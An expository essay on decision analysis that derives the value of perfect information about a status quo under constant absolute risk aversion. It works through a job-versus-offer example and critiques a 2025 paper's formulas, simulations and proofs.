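# Risk aversion and the value of learning about the status quo under CARA utility

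## What does it mean for information to be worth more to a risk-averse person?

The value of information is the most that a person would pay to learn something before making a choice. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints Ronald Howard's 1966 essay, which contains the best-known illustration of the idea. A clairvoyant offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and the decision maker works out the largest fee worth paying. No survey, test or consultant can provide better information about that quantity than a clairvoyant, so this fee is the most that any real inquiry into it could be worth.

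Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same mean. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, cites Hilton's 1981 proof that no general monotonic relationship holds between the degree of risk aversion and the value of information, so a more risk-averse person will not always pay more to find out where they stand. The comparison therefore has to be made for a particular decision and a particular kind of risk aversion. Information is then worth more to a risk-averse person if they would pay more for it than someone who cares only about the mean payoff.

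### The job and the offer

A worker does not know the long-run value of her job, which depends on whether the firm survives, whether the promised promotion arrives and whether she comes to like the work. Another employer has made her an offer with every term in writing. She can stay, take the offer, or first pay to find out what her present job is worth and then decide. Bickel gives similar examples of choices between two actions: whether to launch a product, whether to invest in a risky project, and whether to accept or reject a part in quality control.

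In the model, the status quo (the job she has) pays an amount X, which is normally distributed with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ. The alternative (the offer) pays a known amount m. The expected gap, Δ = μ₀ − m, is positive, so the job pays more on average. For a fixed cost c, she can explore, which means learning X exactly before she chooses. She then keeps the job if X exceeds m and leaves otherwise, so exploring gives her max(X, m) − c.

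This set-up comes from Zeyu He's 2025 paper on search, *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks*, which studies people who look at alternatives they expect to reject, such as job seekers who interview for posts they would not take. Zeyu He argues that they benefit partly by learning about what they already have. That part of the benefit is the gain from learning X when the alternative has a known value.

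The running example sets μ₀ = 10, m = 5 and σ = 10, which can be read as thousands of dollars. The job is worth twice as much as the offer on average, but the gap of 5 is half a standard deviation, so the job has about a 31 per cent chance of being worse than the offer. It also has about a 16 per cent chance of having negative value.

### Putting a price on risk

Expected-utility theorists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function u, which assigns a number to every payoff. The person prefers whichever gamble has the higher mean utility. Howard derives this rule from five axioms about consistent choice, and offers them as a standard people would wish to meet, since their actual behaviour often departs from them. A person is risk-averse if her utility function flattens as payoffs rise, because a loss then lowers her utility more than an equal gain raises it.

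Utility numbers have no meaning of their own, so it helps to convert them to money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. In Howard's example, someone holds a ticket that pays $500 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and would sell it for no less than $150. The certainty equivalent is $150 and the mean payoff is $250. The $100 difference is the risk premium, the amount of mean payoff this person would give up to avoid the risk.

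How large the premium is depends on how sharply u bends. The usual measure, which goes back to Arrow and to Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a paper from 1964, is −u″(x)/u′(x). For most utility functions it changes as the person grows richer or poorer. Under constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, it is the same number γ at every level of wealth, and the utility function takes the exponential form

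u(x) = −exp(−γx), with γ > 0.

The values are all negative, but only their order matters. As γ approaches zero, the person becomes risk-neutral. A person offered an even chance of winning or losing 10 would pay about 2.4 to avoid the bet if γ = 0.05, and about 6.6 if γ = 0.2.

CARA combines neatly with the normal distribution. To find the certainty equivalent of the job, one needs the mean of −exp(−γX), and so has to integrate exp(−γx) against the normal density. The combined exponent is −γx − (x − μ₀)²/2σ². Completing the square turns it into

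−(x − (μ₀ − γσ²))²/2σ² − γμ₀ + γ²σ²/2.

The part that contains x belongs to another normal density, with the same spread and a mean lower by γσ², and any density integrates to one. What remains is

E[u(X)] = −exp(−γμ₀ + γ²σ²/2) = −exp(−γ(μ₀ − γσ²/2)).

The right-hand side is the utility of the sure amount μ₀ − γσ²/2. That amount is the certainty equivalent of the job, and γσ²/2 is the risk premium. This formula for the premium is exact for normal gambles of any size. The textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* shows that for other gambles it is only an approximation, though a good one when the variance is small.

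In the running example σ² is 100, so the premium is 50γ. A worker with γ = 0.05 values her job at 7.5, below its mean of 10 but above the offer. A worker with γ = 0.2 values the same job at 0.

### The default, and why wealth and a fixed cost drop out

The default is the option the person would choose with no further information. A risk-neutral worker compares 10 with 5 and stays. A risk-averse worker compares μ₀ − γσ²/2 with m, so the worker with γ = 0.05 stays and the worker with γ = 0.2 leaves, although both hold the same beliefs about the job. The certainty equivalent of the default is therefore max(μ₀ − γσ²/2, m), which is also how Bickel writes it. In the proof that deals with risk aversion, He's paper keeps the status quo as the default at every γ because its mean is higher, but a higher mean may not be enough to make a risk-averse person choose it.

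Wealth does not affect any of this. If the worker has savings w, her utility from a payoff x is −exp(−γ(w + x)), which equals exp(−γw) times −exp(−γx). Her savings multiply the utility of every option by the same positive number, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Adding a sure amount to a gamble adds exactly that amount to its certainty equivalent, which decision analysts call the delta property. According to a theorem in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility* (2013), a person with a smooth, increasing utility function has this property if and only if her absolute risk aversion is constant.

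A fixed cost works in the same way as wealth, with the sign reversed. The worker pays c whatever she discovers, so exploring has the certainty equivalent of max(X, m) less c. She explores when

CE[max(X, m)] − c > max(μ₀ − γσ²/2, m),

where CE stands for the certainty equivalent. Moving c to the other side gives the quantity that matters:

V(γ) = CE[max(X, m)] − max(μ₀ − γσ²/2, m).

This is the value of information to a person with risk aversion γ. She explores exactly when V(γ) exceeds c, and V(γ) is also the highest fee she would pay, since at that fee exploring and the default are equally good for her. We can subtract the cost at the end only because it is the same in every case. If exploring cost more when the news was bad, the cost would add its own risk.

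Without CARA, the gain in certainty equivalent and the highest acceptable fee can differ. Abbas and Hazen, in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, prove that the two agree in every decision only if utility is linear or exponential, and they credit LaValle with a parallel 1968 result that the value of information is independent of wealth under the same condition. They also explain why the gain in expected utility should not be used to measure value. Even when two departments of one organisation share the same exponential utility function, ranking information sources by utility gain can contradict ranking them by monetary value. Utility gains are even less useful for comparing two people with different values of γ, because their utility scales have no common unit, whereas V(γ) is an amount of money for everyone.

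The worker decides whether to explore before she knows what she will find, so max(X, m) is still a gamble at that point. She may learn that her job is worth 25, or that it is worth −3, in which case she takes the 5. Exploring replaces one gamble with a better one, and V(γ) measures how much better it looks to her in advance.

### Information that can change no choice

Suppose the job is worth either 6 or 14 with equal probability, and the offer is still 5. The mean is 10, as before. A worker with γ = 0.2 values the job at about 8.55, so her risk premium is about 1.45. Learning the job's value before she decides is worth nothing to her, because she would choose the job over the offer in either case.

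She should pay nothing for the information. She stays whether she learns that the job is worth 6 or 14, since both are more than 5. Exploring tells her sooner which value she will get, but she faces the same even chance of 6 or 14 either way. The two certainty equivalents are therefore identical, and V is zero. Being more risk-averse doesn't change this. At γ = 2 the job is worth only about 6.35 to her, whether or not she explores.

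Real people might still pay for an early answer, for peace of mind. Expected-utility theory rules this motive out by assumption. Under one of Howard's five axioms, which he nicknamed the "no fun in gambling" axiom, a person judges a gamble in several stages only by the final prizes and their overall chances, so suspense along the way doesn't matter. Someone who finds waiting painful can still fit the theory if she counts the pain as part of the payoff, but then the payoffs are no longer 6 and 14.

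Now suppose the job is worth either 0 or 20. The mean is still 10, but the worker leaves and collects 5 if she learns that the job is worth 0. Exploring replaces an even chance of 0 or 20 with an even chance of 5 or 20, and it has positive value for her at every level of risk aversion. The greater spread matters here only because one outcome is now below the offer.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that for decisions with finitely many states of the world, information has zero value exactly when some action that was optimal beforehand remains optimal after every message the person might receive. They illustrate this with an owner with CARA utility who can insure a good against total loss, at a price that includes a fixed fee. If she thinks a loss is unlikely enough to go without insurance, a small piece of news about the probability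 of loss has no value to her, because even bad news would not make her buy.

The value also cannot be negative. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives the classical argument that a person who can ignore what she learns is never worse off for having learned it. This, too, depends on expected utility. Wakker showed that people whose preferences violate its independence condition may prefer not to know.

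In the running example, X follows a normal distribution, so it can fall above or below 5. Whichever option is the default, the worker might learn something that makes her switch, so V(γ) is positive for every γ. The size of V(γ), and whether it grows with γ, are harder to determine.

### Two intuitions that disagree

If a cautious worker stays in her job without looking, she carries the whole risk that X is far below 5. If she looks first, the offer puts a floor under her payoff. A risk-neutral worker gains from the floor only because it raises her mean payoff, whereas a cautious worker also gains because it protects her from bad outcomes, which she strongly dislikes. On this view, exploration works partly as insurance, and people who value insurance more should pay more for it. Zeyu He takes this position, holding that risk aversion raises the value of learning about the status quo, and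 raises it further as γ grows.

The opposite intuition is that the most cautious workers should be the least willing to pay to explore. At γ = 0.2, a worker values the job at 0 and the offer at 5, so she would leave without exploring. Taking the offer already protects her from a bad job at no cost, so she would gain from exploring only if she discovered that the job is good enough to stay for. The more risk-averse she is, the less weight she gives to that upside.

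## What is the information worth to a risk-neutral person?

The two intuitions disagree about how the value of information changes as a person becomes more risk-averse, so the natural place to start is with someone who is not risk-averse at all. A risk-neutral worker keeps her job by default, so the value of learning X is the rise in her mean payoff:

V(0) = E[max(X, m)] − μ₀.

This is the risk-neutral benchmark.

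### Deriving the benchmark

Because a worker who explores leaves whenever X is below m, the integral for her mean payoff splits at X = m:

E[max(X, m)] = m · P(X < m) + ∫ₘ^∞ x f(x) dx,

where f is the density of X. Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for its cumulative probability. The job is worse than the offer when X lies more than Δ below its mean, which happens with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), so the cases in which she leaves contribute mΦ(−Δ/σ).

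For the cases in which she stays, substitute x = μ₀ + σz, so that z counts standard deviations from the mean. The integral becomes

μ₀[1 − Φ(−Δ/σ)] + σ ∫ zφ(z) dz, taken over z > −Δ/σ.

The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral that remains equals φ(−Δ/σ), which is the same as φ(Δ/σ) because the bell curve is symmetric. Adding the two contributions and subtracting μ₀ leaves

V(0) = σφ(Δ/σ) − ΔΦ(−Δ/σ).

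In the running example, Δ/σ is 0.5, φ(0.5) is 0.352 and Φ(−0.5) is 0.309, so V(0) = 3.52 − 1.54 = 1.98. If the units are thousands of dollars, a worker who cares only about her mean payoff would pay up to about $1,980 to find out what her job is worth.

A simpler calculation also gives the 1.98. The payoff max(X, m) equals X + max(m − X, 0), which is the job plus the right to swap it for m. In finance this right is called a put option, and V(0) is its mean payoff. The worker uses it in 31 per cent of cases. In those cases the job is worth −1.4 on average, so swapping it for 5 gains her an average of 6.4, and 31 per cent of 6.4 is 1.98. In the other 69 per cent she keeps the job, as she would have without looking, and gains nothing.

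### How the benchmark changes with uncertainty and the gap

V(0) rises with σ at the rate φ(Δ/σ). Differentiating the formula also produces two terms in Δ²/σ², which come from the change in the chance of leaving. They cancel because a worker on the borderline between leaving and staying is indifferent, so a small change in that chance has no first-order effect on her expected payoff. In the running example, an extra unit of σ adds about 0.35 to the value, and the rate can never exceed φ(0), which is about 0.40.

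When Δ rises, V(0) falls at the rate Φ(−Δ/σ), the chance that she leaves, because a better offer benefits her only if she takes it. Raising the offer from 5 to 6 raises the value of information from 1.98 to 2.30. Raising it to 10 closes the gap and raises the value to 3.99, the highest it can be with σ = 10. If the offer goes above 10, a risk-neutral worker leaves by default, and learning about the job is useful because it might persuade her to stay. With an offer of 15, the value is 1.98 again. The peak at indifference does not depend on the normal distribution. Bickel cites a 1982 proof by Mehrez and Stulman that perfect information is worth most to a risk-neutral person at that point, if the distribution shifts without changing shape.

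For large σ the benchmark approaches σ/√(2π) − Δ/2. The gap Δ is then small compared with the uncertainty, so she leaves the job in nearly half of cases and gives up its average advantage, Δ, each time. The approximation gives 5.48 at σ = 20, close to the exact 5.73, but only 1.49 at σ = 10, well short of the exact 1.98.

A larger standard deviation does not raise the value of information for every distribution. Suppose the job is worth 6 with probability 0.9 and 46 with probability 0.1. Its mean is still 10 and its standard deviation is 12, more than in the running example, but the job is never worth less than the offer, so learning its value is worth nothing. Bickel cites a general result from Gould in 1974 that more uncertainty need not make information more valuable. Under the normal distribution, a larger σ does make information more valuable, because it always lengthens the tail below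 m.

### The two-action problem

Bickel credits this formula to Robert Schlaifer's 1959 book on statistics for business decisions, where the expression φ(d) − dΦ(−d), with d = Δ/σ, appears as the "unit-normal linear-loss integral". The benchmark is σ times this expression, so for a given d it is proportional to σ. Bickel's example is an oil company deciding whether to drill a well whose value has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, where not drilling pays nothing. The gap is again half a standard deviation, and σ is twice the worker's in the units used here, so perfect information is worth $3.96 million, twice 1.98.

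The word "loss" comes from an equivalent way of calculating the same amount. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) developed the theory around opportunity loss, or regret, which is how much less a person's chosen act yields than the best act would have. A worker who stays has an opportunity loss of m − X if the job is worse than the offer, and none if it is better. Perfect information removes this loss, so her mean opportunity loss from staying without looking is V(0).

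The same book contains a choice between two agricultural processes, one with a known profit and one whose profit depends on an unknown quantity. This is the choice between offer and job in another setting. Raiffa and Schlaifer worked that example with exponential utility, as a mathematical illustration, but for their main results on two-act problems they assumed that utility is linear in the unknown quantity. They claimed little priority for their formulas and offered "better than even money" that any particular one had already appeared in print.

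### Inspecting options one expects to reject

Zeyu He uses "catalytic exploration" to mean looking at options one expects to reject, and the risk-neutral benchmark is the core of the paper's explanation of it. A person has a status quo worth μ₀ + ε, where ε is a normal shock with mean zero, and meets an alternative whose uncertain quality θ has a lower mean, μ₁. If she pays c, she learns both ε and θ and then takes the better option. She receives the benefit later, so she multiplies it by a discount factor δ and explores when the discounted benefit exceeds c.

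The benefit, which the paper calls option value, is E[max(X, θ)] − μ₀, where X = μ₀ + ε. Zeyu He adds and subtracts the mean payoff she would get if the alternative were worth exactly μ₁, which splits the option value into two parts:

- the switching part, E[max(X, θ)] − E[max(X, μ₁)], which comes from uncertainty about the alternative;
- the status-quo part, E[max(X, μ₁)] − μ₀, which comes from uncertainty about what she already has.

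With μ₁ in place of m, the status-quo part is the benchmark.

The running example uses the paper's baseline calibration, which also sets c = 1, δ = 0.9 and the standard deviation of θ at 1. The status-quo part is 1.98 and the switching part is only 0.02. This imbalance arises because the alternative is nearly certain and has little to do with its being worse. The choice depends on the difference X − θ, so the whole option value follows the same formula with σ replaced by the square root of the sum of the two variances. If θ had a standard deviation of 10, the same as the job's, the switching part would be 1.51. If the gap were also 20 instead of 5, the status-quo part would be 0.08 and the switching part 0.42.

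One of Zeyu He's main conclusions is that someone facing a sufficiently inferior alternative should study the status quo and ignore the alternative. The proof assumes that the status-quo part stays above some positive level as the gap widens, but an earlier proof in the same paper correctly shows that it shrinks to zero, which undercuts the conclusion.

### Jobs, dating and reassurance

Zeyu He's main examples come from markets where people search much more often than they switch. Marinescu and Wolthoff documented workers applying for jobs that pay less than their current ones, and Zeyu He suggests that these workers use interviews to benchmark their current terms. Rosenfeld and Thomas found that online dating produced far more browsing without a proportional rise in new relationships. Zeyu He takes this as a sign that people browse partly to assess the relationship they have.

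These patterns are compatible with the model, but one would also expect them if applications and swipes take little effort and most of them fail. The job example has a further problem, because an interview mainly tells a worker what other employers would pay her, which is information about m, while in the model she must learn about X, the worth of her current job. A worker who knows her salary but not her market value is uncertain about the alternative. The paper proposes testing whether laws that require employers to disclose pay reduce applications, as they should if workers search to learn about their current jobs, but it does not run the test.

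The paper also describes exploration as validation, as a mirror, and as affirmation of what one already has. Affirmation has no value in the model. If the worker could learn X but had to keep the job, her mean payoff would be 10 with or without the information, and the status-quo part would be zero. In Zeyu He's own proof, that part equals the probability of leaving multiplied by the average gain from leaving. X averages 15.1 when a worker explores and stays, so she thinks better of her job, and −1.4 when she explores and leaves. The average across all cases is still 10, so she cannot expect exploring to bring good news.

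London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, reach a similar result for people unsure of their own values. They assume that a person now values an option at the average of the values she might give it after reflection, so she does not expect reflection to make the option look better. Reflection is still worth something because it divides a coarse option into finer ones and lets her choose among them. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind, so they can both benefit by dividing it in a way neither had considered.

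Zeyu He concludes that uncertainty alone can drive exploration even when the probability of switching approaches zero. For a fixed gap, this is wrong. The probability of switching approaches one half as σ grows, and it approaches zero only as σ shrinks, when the value of information also approaches zero. But exploration can still be frequent when switching is infrequent. A worker in the running example should explore whenever it costs less than 1.98, although she has a 69 per cent chance of keeping her job.

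### The simulation table

Zeyu He checks the theory with 10,000 simulated choices at each of several levels of uncertainty. The switching rates match the formula, but the values do not.

| σ | Chance of leaving, formula | Switching rate, He | Value, formula | Value, He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.159 | 0.161 | 0.42 | 0.292 |
| 10 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 1.98 | 0.991 |
| 15 | 0.369 | 0.371 | 3.81 | 1.733 |
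| 20 | 0.401 | 0.402 | 5.73 | 2.485 |

Chance cannot explain the difference, since with 10,000 draws the standard error at σ = 10 would be below 0.1. Nor can discounting, because 0.9 times 1.98 is 1.78, still well above the simulated 0.991. The simulated values also conflict with the rest of the table. At σ = 10 a benefit of 0.991 would not cover the cost of 1, so nobody should explore, yet Zeyu He reports that 94 per cent do. The paper describes the ratio of value to σ as converging towards a theoretical limit of about 0.40, but at σ = 20 the simulated ratio is 0.12, while the formula gives 0.29.

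A separate mistake affects the paper's rule for when exploration is worthwhile. Zeyu He drops the Δ/2 term from the large-σ approximation and concludes that σ must exceed roughly c√(2π), which is 2.5 when c = 1. With a gap of 5, information is worth only 0.02 at σ = 2.5 and reaches a value of 1 when σ is about 7.1.

As of its 24 December 2025 update, EconPapers, an index of economics research, showed no revision of He's November 2025 paper. The errors in the table do not affect the formula, which Schlaifer's older derivation supports independently. The risk-neutral benchmark in the running example is therefore 1.98, about twice the simulated figure.

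## How does the insurance effect raise the value of information?

Exploring raises a risk-averse worker's mean payoff by 1.98, the same as for a risk-neutral worker, if both would otherwise keep the job. The insurance effect is the extra gain she gets because exploring also makes her payoff less risky, which has no value to a risk-neutral worker.

We first consider people who would keep the status quo without information. They value the job at least as highly as the offer, so μ₀ − γσ²/2 ≥ m, or equivalently γ ≤ 2Δ/σ². In the running example, this limit is 0.1. A worker with exactly that γ values the job at 5 and is indifferent between staying and leaving. A worker with a higher γ takes the offer by default, and the value of information behaves differently for her.

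### A floor under the job

A worker who does not explore must accept or refuse the offer without knowing X, so the offer protects her from a bad job only if she gives up the chance of a good one. If she explores, she can decide after learning X.

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, study outside options, which are fallbacks a person can use after seeing how a risk turned out. Their examples include bankruptcy for a firm whose project fails, and retraining or divorce for someone unhappy with an occupation or a marriage. They prove that having an outside option always makes a person's choices among risky prospects less risk-averse. Adam Smith anticipated part of this idea in 1776, when he argued that limited liability encourages people to take risks with their money that they would refuse in a private partnership.

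In the model, a worker who explores a job worth x can fall back on an offer worth m, so her utility is u(max(x, m)). This function is flat below m because she takes the offer however far below m the job turns out to be. Suppose m = 5 and a worker with γ = 0.05 can choose between two jobs with a mean of 10, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 20. If she has to commit without exploring, she values the first at 7.5 and the second at 0. If she can explore and fall back on the offer, she values them at about 10.8 and 12.4, before the cost of exploring, so she prefers the riskier job even though her γ is the same.

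This theorem concerns only how she chooses once she has the fallback. How much she would pay to get the fallback depends on how much risk it removes.

### Splitting the value in two

A certainty equivalent is a mean less a risk premium. Write π(X) for the premium on the job and π(max(X, m)) for the premium on the payoff from exploring. For someone who would otherwise stay, the value of information is then

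V(γ) = {E[max(X, m)] − μ₀} + {π(X) − π(max(X, m))}.

The first bracket is the risk-neutral benchmark, V(0), and the second is the insurance effect. Zeyu He uses the same split to prove that risk aversion raises the value of exploring.

In the running example, a worker with γ = 0.05 has a risk premium of 2.5 if she stays without looking. If she explores, the mean payoff is 11.98 and she values the gamble at 10.76, so her premium falls by 1.28 to 1.22. Adding this reduction to the benchmark of 1.98 gives 3.26, the most she would pay to explore.

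| γ | Risk premium, staying without looking | Risk premium, exploring | Insurance effect | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 3.26 |
| 0.08 | 4.00 | 1.81 | 2.19 | 4.17 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 2.15 | 2.85 | 4.83 |

At γ = 0.1 the insurance effect is larger than the benchmark, so the worker would pay more than twice as much for the information as a risk-neutral worker would. The benchmark is the same in every row, so the insurance effect accounts for all the growth in the last column.

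Exploring removes only part of the risk. The worker still does not know whether she will end up with 5 or 25, and at γ = 0.1 she would give up 2.15 of her mean payoff to remove that uncertainty.

The insurance effect also grows quickly with σ. If the standard deviation of the job rises from 10 to 14, a worker with γ = 0.05 still stays by default, though only just. The benchmark rises from 1.98 to 3.44, and the insurance effect more than doubles, from 1.28 to 2.91.

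### What the put option is worth to the person who holds the job

A risk-neutral worker values the put option that comes with exploring at its mean payoff, 1.98. A risk-averse worker values it differently because its worth to her depends on what else she holds.

Finance has a name for the amount she would pay. In *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007), the indifference price of a claim is the highest price that an investor with exponential utility would pay for it, given the risky position she already has. If the position is the job and the claim is the put, the price p solves

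E[u(X + max(m − X, 0) − p)] = E[u(X)].

For a worker who would otherwise stay, p is the value of information.

Now suppose a stranger with the same γ and no stake in the job could buy the put for cash settlement, receiving m − X whenever the job turned out worse than the offer. The stranger would pay about 1.62 for γ = 0.05 and about 1.36 for γ = 0.1. Both prices are below 1.98, and the price falls as γ rises, because to the stranger the put is only a gamble that pays nothing 69 per cent of the time and an uncertain amount otherwise.

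The worker with the job would pay 3.26 and 4.83 for the same put. It pays her most when the job is worst, so it offsets a risk she already bears. Its payments are as uncertain for her as for the stranger, but they make her total payoff less uncertain. A homeowner values fire insurance for the same reason, although the policy alone is a gamble that usually loses money.

A better offer raises the strike price of the worker's put, which is the amount she can swap her job for. When the offer rises from 5 to 6, the value of information rises by 0.33 for a risk-neutral worker and by 0.43 for one with γ = 0.05. The higher offer helps both in the same 31 to 34 per cent of cases, but the risk-averse worker gives those cases more weight because they are her worst.

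The comparison assumes that she cannot buy this protection elsewhere. If an insurer sold the put at a fair price, she would have less reason to create one by exploring.

### A formula for the value

The figures in the table come from an exact formula, and deriving it takes little more than the calculation that gave the certainty equivalent of the job. Split the expected utility from exploring at X = m:

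E[u(max(X, m))] = −exp(−γm) Φ(−Δ/σ) − ∫ₘ^∞ exp(−γx) f(x) dx.

The first term covers the cases in which she leaves and receives m. In the second, completing the square turns exp(−γx) f(x) into the constant exp(−γμ₀ + γ²σ²/2) times a normal density with standard deviation σ and mean μ₀ − γσ². In the earlier calculation the integral ran over the whole line and the density contributed one. Here it runs only from m upwards, so the density contributes its area above m, which is

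Φ((μ₀ − γσ² − m)/σ) = Φ(Δ/σ − γσ).

The expected utility is therefore

−exp(−γm) Φ(−Δ/σ) − exp(−γ(μ₀ − γσ²/2)) Φ(Δ/σ − γσ).

To convert this to money, drop the minus sign, take the logarithm and divide by −γ. Then subtract the certainty equivalent of staying, μ₀ − γσ²/2, which is the same as multiplying the expression inside the logarithm by exp(γ(μ₀ − γσ²/2)). The result, for γ up to 2Δ/σ², is

V(γ) = −(1/γ) ln[exp(γΔ − γ²σ²/2) Φ(−Δ/σ) + Φ(Δ/σ − γσ)].

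With γ = 0.05, the exponential is exp(0.25 − 0.125) = 1.133, Φ(−0.5) is 0.309 and Φ(0) is 0.5. The bracket is therefore 0.850, its logarithm is −0.163, and multiplying by −20 gives a value of 3.26. With γ = 0.1, the exponent is zero and both probabilities are 0.309, so the bracket is 0.617 and the value is 4.83.

The formula reduces to the benchmark V(0) as γ approaches zero. For small γ, the exponential is about 1 + γΔ, and Φ(Δ/σ − γσ) is about Φ(Δ/σ) − γσφ(Δ/σ). Since Φ(−Δ/σ) and Φ(Δ/σ) sum to one, the bracket in the formula is about 1 − γ[σφ(Δ/σ) − ΔΦ(−Δ/σ)]. The term multiplying γ is V(0), and −(1/γ) ln(1 − γV(0)) tends to V(0).

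Bickel published this formula in 2008, using risk tolerance R in place of 1/γ, and believed it was new because earlier authors had concentrated on risk-neutral decisions. The oil company in that paper has a risk tolerance of $100 million. Perfect information about the well is worth $4.90 million to it, compared with $3.96 million to a risk-neutral company, so insurance accounts for about $0.94 million of the value.

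In the formula, V/σ depends only on Δ/σ, the gap measured in standard deviations, and γσ, the uncertainty relative to the person's risk tolerance. The oil company has the same two ratios as the worker with γ = 0.02. Its standard deviation in millions of dollars is twice hers in thousands, so information is worth $4.90 million to the company and $2.45 thousand to her.

Zeyu He calls a closed form "intractable", but the paper's appendix evaluates both integrals in the expected utility, and taking a logarithm and subtracting then gives the formula. Zeyu He refers readers to a later appendix for a numerical analysis of risk-averse agents, but that appendix gives no value of γ and no results for CARA utility.

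### Why a smaller variance is not enough

To show that the insurance effect is positive, Zeyu He argues that cutting off the lower tail of X reduces its variance, and that the CARA risk premium increases with variance. The first claim is correct, and in the running example the variance falls from 100 to about 55. The second claim relies on the formula γ × variance/2, which is exact only for normal gambles, and max(X, m) is not normal.

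One gamble can have a smaller variance than another but a much larger risk premium. A person with γ = 0.05 would pay about 2.4 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 10, which has a variance of 100. The same person would pay about 12.3 to avoid a gamble that loses 90 with probability 0.01 and wins 0.91 with probability 0.99, even though its mean is also zero and its variance is only 82. Variance gives the same weight to equal deviations above and below the mean, whereas a risk-averse person with CARA utility cares much more about the one below.

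For max(X, m) this asymmetry works in the worker's favour. Exploring puts a floor at 5 and leaves the upper tail unchanged, so most of the remaining variance comes from good outcomes, and the variance formula overstates the remaining risk. With γ = 0.05 the formula gives an insurance effect of 1.12, against a true value of 1.28. With γ = 0.1 it gives 2.23, against 2.85. At γ = 0.01 the approximation is almost exact, giving a total value of 2.20 against a true 2.21. Zeyu He's argument is therefore sound for someone who is only slightly risk-averse, and its conclusion also holds in some cases the proof doesn't cover.

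An exact argument uses a different measure of spread, which Bickel and Lehmann introduced in statistics and Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2004) review in *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk*. One gamble is more dispersed than another if any two of its percentiles are at least as far apart as the same two percentiles of the other. In the running example, the tenth and ninetieth percentiles of X are −2.8 and 22.8, which are 25.6 apart, while those of max(X, m) are 5 and 22.8, which are 17.8 apart. The floor at m either shrinks the distance between any two percentiles or leaves it unchanged, so X is more dispersed than max(X, m).

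Every risk-averse person who maximises expected utility weakly prefers the less dispersed of two gambles with the same mean. Subtracting their own means from X and max(X, m) gives two gambles with mean zero, and the one from max(X, m) is still less dispersed. Under CARA, subtracting a sure amount does not change a risk premium, so max(X, m) has the smaller premium. The insurance effect is therefore positive at every γ above zero, without any approximation.

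### The value rises with risk aversion

Zeyu He's proof compares a risk-averse person with a risk-neutral one, so it does not establish the proposition's further claim that the effect grows with γ. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests* that a result about risk-averse and risk-neutral people usually needs extra conditions before it extends to comparing a risk-averse person with a more risk-averse one.

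Intuition about insurance does not close the gap either. A more risk-averse person will always pay at least as much for full insurance, but Chateauneuf and colleagues recall Ross's finding that this can fail for partial insurance. Suppose a project pays nothing with probability one half, and otherwise pays 15 or 25 with equal probability. An insurer offers to replace the uncertain prize with a sure 20, leaving the chance of getting nothing unchanged. A person with γ = 0.05 would pay about 0.17 for this policy, and one with γ = 0.2 only about 0.05. The more risk-averse person worries mostly about getting nothing, which the policy does not prevent and its price makes slightly worse.

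Exploring is also partial insurance, but it helps in the worst outcomes. Suppose two workers would both stay by default and have risk aversion γ₁ < γ₂. Let p be the most the first worker would pay to explore, so that she is indifferent between keeping the job without looking and receiving max(X, m) − p. The proof shows that the second worker strictly prefers to pay p and explore.

F(x) is the probability that the job's pay X is at most x, and G(x) is the probability that max(X, m) − p is at most x. A worker who explores never ends up with less than m − p, so below that point G is zero while F is positive. From m − p upwards, her payoff after the fee is at most x exactly when X is at most x + p, so G(x) = F(x + p), which is greater than F(x). The two curves therefore cross once, at m − p.

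For the worker with γ = 0.05, p is 3.26 and the crossing is at 1.74. Paying to explore removes the 20 per cent chance of ending up below 1.74 that she would face if she kept the job without looking, but it lowers her chance of ending up above 10 from 50 to 37 per cent.

Integration by parts gives the difference in expected utility between exploring at price p and staying, for a utility function u, as

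∫ u′(x) [F(x) − G(x)] dx.

The term in brackets is positive below m − p and negative above it. The integral therefore weighs gains among low payoffs against losses among higher ones, and the weights are marginal utilities. For the first worker the two sides cancel, because she is indifferent. The ratio of the second worker's marginal utility to the first worker's is

(γ₂/γ₁) exp(−(γ₂ − γ₁)x),

which falls as x rises. Compared with the first worker, she puts relatively more weight on every gain below m − p than on any loss above it. Gains and losses that cancel for the first worker must therefore add up to a net gain for the second. At price p she strictly prefers to explore, so she would pay more than p, and V(γ₂) is greater than V(γ₁). If the first worker is risk-neutral, her marginal utility is constant and the ratio still falls with x, so the same argument shows that V(γ₂) exceeds the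 benchmark.

At a price of 3.26, a worker with γ = 0.1 values the payoff from exploring at 6.57 after the fee and the job at 5. Exploring therefore gives her a surplus of 1.57, which is the difference between 4.83 and 3.26.

The argument needs only a single crossing and a ratio of marginal utilities that falls with x, so it does not depend on CARA. The ratio falls whenever one person is more risk-averse than the other in the Arrow–Pratt sense. Jewitt (1987) proves in *Risk Aversion and the Choice Between Risky Prospects* that if the distribution function of one gamble crosses that of another once from below, and some person weakly prefers the first gamble, then every more risk-averse person weakly prefers it too. The theorem does not apply to the project example when the price is positive, because the distribution functions with and without the policy then cross more than once.

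Bleichrodt and colleagues used the theorem for medical tests. Their patient may have a disease, and the treatment helps the sick but harms the healthy. If the disease is rare enough, the patient goes untreated unless a test finds it. A perfect test then raises average health, because the sick get treated, and narrows the spread of outcomes, because the sick had the worst health. A more risk-averse patient who would also go untreated without the test would give up more health to have it.

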